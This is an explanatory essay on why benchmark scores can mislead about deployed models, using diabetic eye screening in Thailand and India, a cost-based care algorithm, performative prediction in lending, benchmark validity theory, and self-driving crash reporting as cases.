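Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand has about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Google developed a system that detects the damage in photographs of the eye. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the system was expected to be over 90% accurate and give a result within ten minutes, while the wait for a specialist could be ten weeks.

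*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is based on observations of and interviews with nurses at eleven Thai clinics. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to assess. Nurses often took the photographs in bad light, sometimes dozens an hour, and slow internet connections delayed the results. Clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The mistake was to assume that clinics would produce photographs as good as those used in training. Measuring accuracy only on accepted images would not have revealed this problem.

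The system's diagnoses were accurate in Thai clinics. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) used it to screen 7,651 patients at nine sites. For sight-threatening disease, it was 94.7% accurate and caught 91.4% of cases, while specialists who checked the same images caught 84.8%. However, the trial excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that 8% to 39% of images were rejected in Thailand.

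The largest success comes from southern India, where the system had screened more than 600,000 people. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the system's results with specialists' grades for 4,537 randomly sampled patients from 45 sites. The system detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly classified 96.4% of the other patients as not severe, in line with earlier studies. It graded four severe cases as moderate, but clinics refer moderate cases too, so no severe case in the sample was missed.

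The accuracy probably held up because the training data included images from Indian hospitals and because the system rejected photographs it was likely to misread. However, these rejections left 20.9% of the images ungraded for retinopathy, while specialists couldn't grade 13.1%. For patients over 60, the system's rejection rate was about a third. The sample also included only images on which three specialists had reached agreement, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

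One system's success is weak evidence that its competitors will also work. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that several systems in India caught between 59.7% and 97.7% of cases. The University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* reports that algorithms from five companies performed worse than the companies had claimed when tested on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans.

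### Predicting cost in place of need

A model can predict its label accurately and still be wrong for its purpose. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as regular contact with a nurse. This care was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted patients' medical costs for the next year.

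The study covered about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at a large academic hospital. At a given score, Black and White patients went on to have similar costs, so the algorithm passed the test its developers had set. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital enrolled people automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

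Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one gets $5,000 of care a year and the other, who lives far from a clinic, gets $3,200. A model that predicted cost perfectly would rank the second patient lower, and more data or a better surrogate loss would not change this.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%. They and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the disparity by 84%.

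### How representative the cases are

Researchers and journalists have more reason to write about a model that disappoints than about one that works as expected. Suppose 200 hospitals each install a model, and 20 of the models do much worse than promised. If researchers publish studies of half of the failures and a twentieth of the successes, the published cases will include ten failures and nine successes, although only 10% of the models failed.

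There is also a bias in the other direction, because companies control much of the data and have a reason to publish good results. Many of the researchers on the Indian study worked at Google. Brant and colleagues believed theirs was the first large report on how an approved AI eye-screening system performed after release, and they urged other companies to publish such figures. Nobody can tell from the published cases which bias is stronger, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

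A single well-studied case can prove that a cause of failure exists. The Michigan study refutes the claim that a vendor's score alone is enough to rely on, and Zech and colleagues showed how a difference in disease rates can inflate a score. Estimating how often models fail would require a random sample from a list of all installations. Testing one model at several hospitals partly addresses this problem, because the study reports the good sites along with the bad ones.

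### When predictions change the outcome

In all these cases, one can at least imagine a test set from the right population. This is harder when a model's predictions affect the outcomes it is predicting. A traffic app, for example, can send so many drivers down a quiet road that it becomes congested. *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, develops a theory of such models.

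Let D(θ) be the data distribution that results when people use a model with weights θ. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[L(y, f_θ(x))], with (x, y) from D(θ)

An ordinary test set comes from a time when people used an older model or no model, so a score on it estimates the new model's risk on the old distribution.

Suppose a bank lends to a group of borrowers it can't tell apart, and charges them more interest when it predicts more defaults. The higher payments cause further defaults, so that

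actual default rate = 6% + 0.4 × predicted default rate

The bank used to set its interest rates as if 5% of borrowers would default. It now trains a model on the resulting data, uses the model for a while, and retrains it on the new data.

| | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| First model | 8.0% | 9.2% |
| Second model | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| Third model | 9.7% | 9.9% |
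| After many rounds | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The first model predicts that 8% of borrowers will default. Held-out loans from the old period would match that prediction, but 9.2% of borrowers default once the bank uses the model. After many rounds of retraining, the predicted default rate matches the actual one. A model is *performatively stable* if it minimizes the average loss on the distribution that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

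Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex in the weights and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In the loan example with squared error, the response has to be below 1, and it is 0.4. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, whose loss is not convex in the weights.

A stable model may not have the lowest performative risk. At the stable prediction of 10%, the average squared error is 0.09. If the bank wrongly predicted no defaults, it would charge less interest, only 6% of borrowers would default, and the average squared error would fall to 0.06.

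A model with low performative risk can also be bad for borrowers. If the response were 1.2 instead of 0.4, predictions would rise from 5% to 12%, 20% and 30%, and eventually to 100%. Everyone would then default as predicted, so the model would be stable and score perfectly even on data from actual use. The bank would have to compare outcomes under different lending policies to discover the harm.

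A sepsis alert can have similar effects. It may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are among the signs researchers use to identify sepsis in the records, so the alert is more likely to be counted as correct. It may also lead to treatment that prevents organ damage, in which case a useful alert is counted as a false alarm. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts could have inflated the measured accuracy, but they consider a large effect less likely because sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. However, rates could also have stayed steady because the two effects cancelled each other out.

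### From a score to a decision

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* adapts *validity theory*, which psychologists developed to judge what conclusions a test score can support. Validity is a property of a conclusion rather than of the benchmark, so the same score can justify one claim and not another, depending on which further assumptions hold. The paper distinguishes five kinds of inference.

| Inference | What someone concludes from the score | What must also be true |
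|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model will do as well on more data from the same source | The test data are i.i.d., numerous enough and independent of the model |
| Extrapolation | It will do as well on related benchmarks | Performance is robust to changes in the data and the problem, and the score is informative about other measures |
| Conceptualization | It will do as well at the task the benchmark represents | The problem, the data and the measure capture the task |
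| Predictability | No model could do much better | Researchers tried varied models with enough data and measured the relevant features |
| Decision | People should act on the model in a certain way | The rule for acting reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects |

Hoeffding's inequality supports only the first inference. The cost algorithm failed at conceptualization because cost did not represent need, and using it to choose patients was also unfair. In the Thai clinics, the diagnoses were good, but patients made unnecessary trips because of the rule for rejected images. The loan model with a response of 1.2 fails the last condition because of its effect on borrowers.

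The paper recommends stating the intended conclusion, listing the conditions it depends on, gathering evidence for and against each one, and narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. It applies this method to the 2017 challenge to predict outcomes at age 15 from data on American families. On a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average and 1 is perfect, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a parent's layoff. One might conclude from these scores that life outcomes are unpredictable.

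The predictability conditions were only partly met. The 160 submissions used varied methods, but the data had about three times as many features as families. Researchers later interviewed 40 of the families and found that the survey had missed important facts. One girl, for example, had better grades than predicted because of strong support from people outside her immediate family. Another study predicted the hourly wages of people in their 40s much better, with a score of 0.53. The paper concludes more narrowly that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, especially for young people in marginalized groups.

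The framework helps people find the weakest step in an argument, but it doesn't set how much evidence is enough. For example, a hospital would still have to decide whether a model that is right about one in five of the patients it flags is worth the staff's time.

### Testing assumptions in stages

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing such conditions in order of the resources each test requires. It distinguishes *task assumptions*, which evaluators can check by comparing benchmark conversations with real ones, from *outcome assumptions*, which depend on what people do after the conversation.

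The main example is a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to decide what was wrong with a patient and what to do about it. When given a complete description written by doctors, the models identified the right condition in 95% of cases. People who used the models got it right only 34% of the time, no better than people without them. Raman and colleagues divided this drop in accuracy into steps.

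| What changed | Right condition | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write one complete prompt | 95% | |
| Patients write the prompt | 83% | 12 points |
| Users have a conversation with the model | 64% | 19 points |
| Users make the final decision | 34% | 30 points |

A better benchmark could have revealed the first 31 points of the loss before release, but finding the remaining 30 required an experiment with people. The exact split is uncertain because it comes from one trial, the 12 and the 19 would change if the steps came in a different order, and the 30 is what was left over.

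Raman and colleagues suggest that the makers of every benchmark publish a *BenchmarkCard*, which lists facts such as who wrote the questions and whether the model's answer counts as the final decision. Someone who wants to use a model would then:

1. Compare the card with the planned use.
2. Collect a sample of real conversations.
3. Measure how much performance drops on them, and improve the model if the drop is large.
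4. Decide which assumptions about people's behavior matter most and lack evidence.
5. Test those in behavioral studies or randomized trials before release.

They answer the objection that this costs too much by arguing that the early steps need only small samples and can show which expensive trials are necessary. They also call for a public database of trials, which could make unpublished results easier to notice. Nobody has yet shown that the cards or the procedure lead to better decisions.

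Some hospitals already use parts of such a sequence. The silent run in Massachusetts tested the sepsis model on live patients before any clinician saw an alert. Because clinicians couldn't act on the alerts, the alerts didn't affect the labels, but the run also couldn't show whether they help patients. After the Indian eye-screening program released its model, specialists graded a random sample of about 400 images every quarter, which could reveal a decline in the model's performance caused by new cameras or different patients.

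Data that a company collects for another purpose are a poor substitute for planned checks. Lin, Guo and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026). US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, but the reports don't include how far the cars drove. A company that reports 20 crashes may be safer than one that reports 10 if its cars drove ten times as far. Even crashes per mile can mislead if one fleet drives on quiet suburban roads and the other in city traffic. Studies of Waymo's cars do account for mileage, including one that compared crash rates over 7.14 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers. But Waymo took part in that research, and outsiders lack the detailed records needed to repeat it.

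Lin and colleagues propose an *evaluation contract*, a written statement that specifies the claim, the outcome that will count as evidence, the amount and conditions of use, the comparison group, and who can see the data. They report no new measurements and don't test the idea. Their most practical advice is to decide before release what to record, because a company that didn't log mileage and road conditions from the start may be unable to recover them later.
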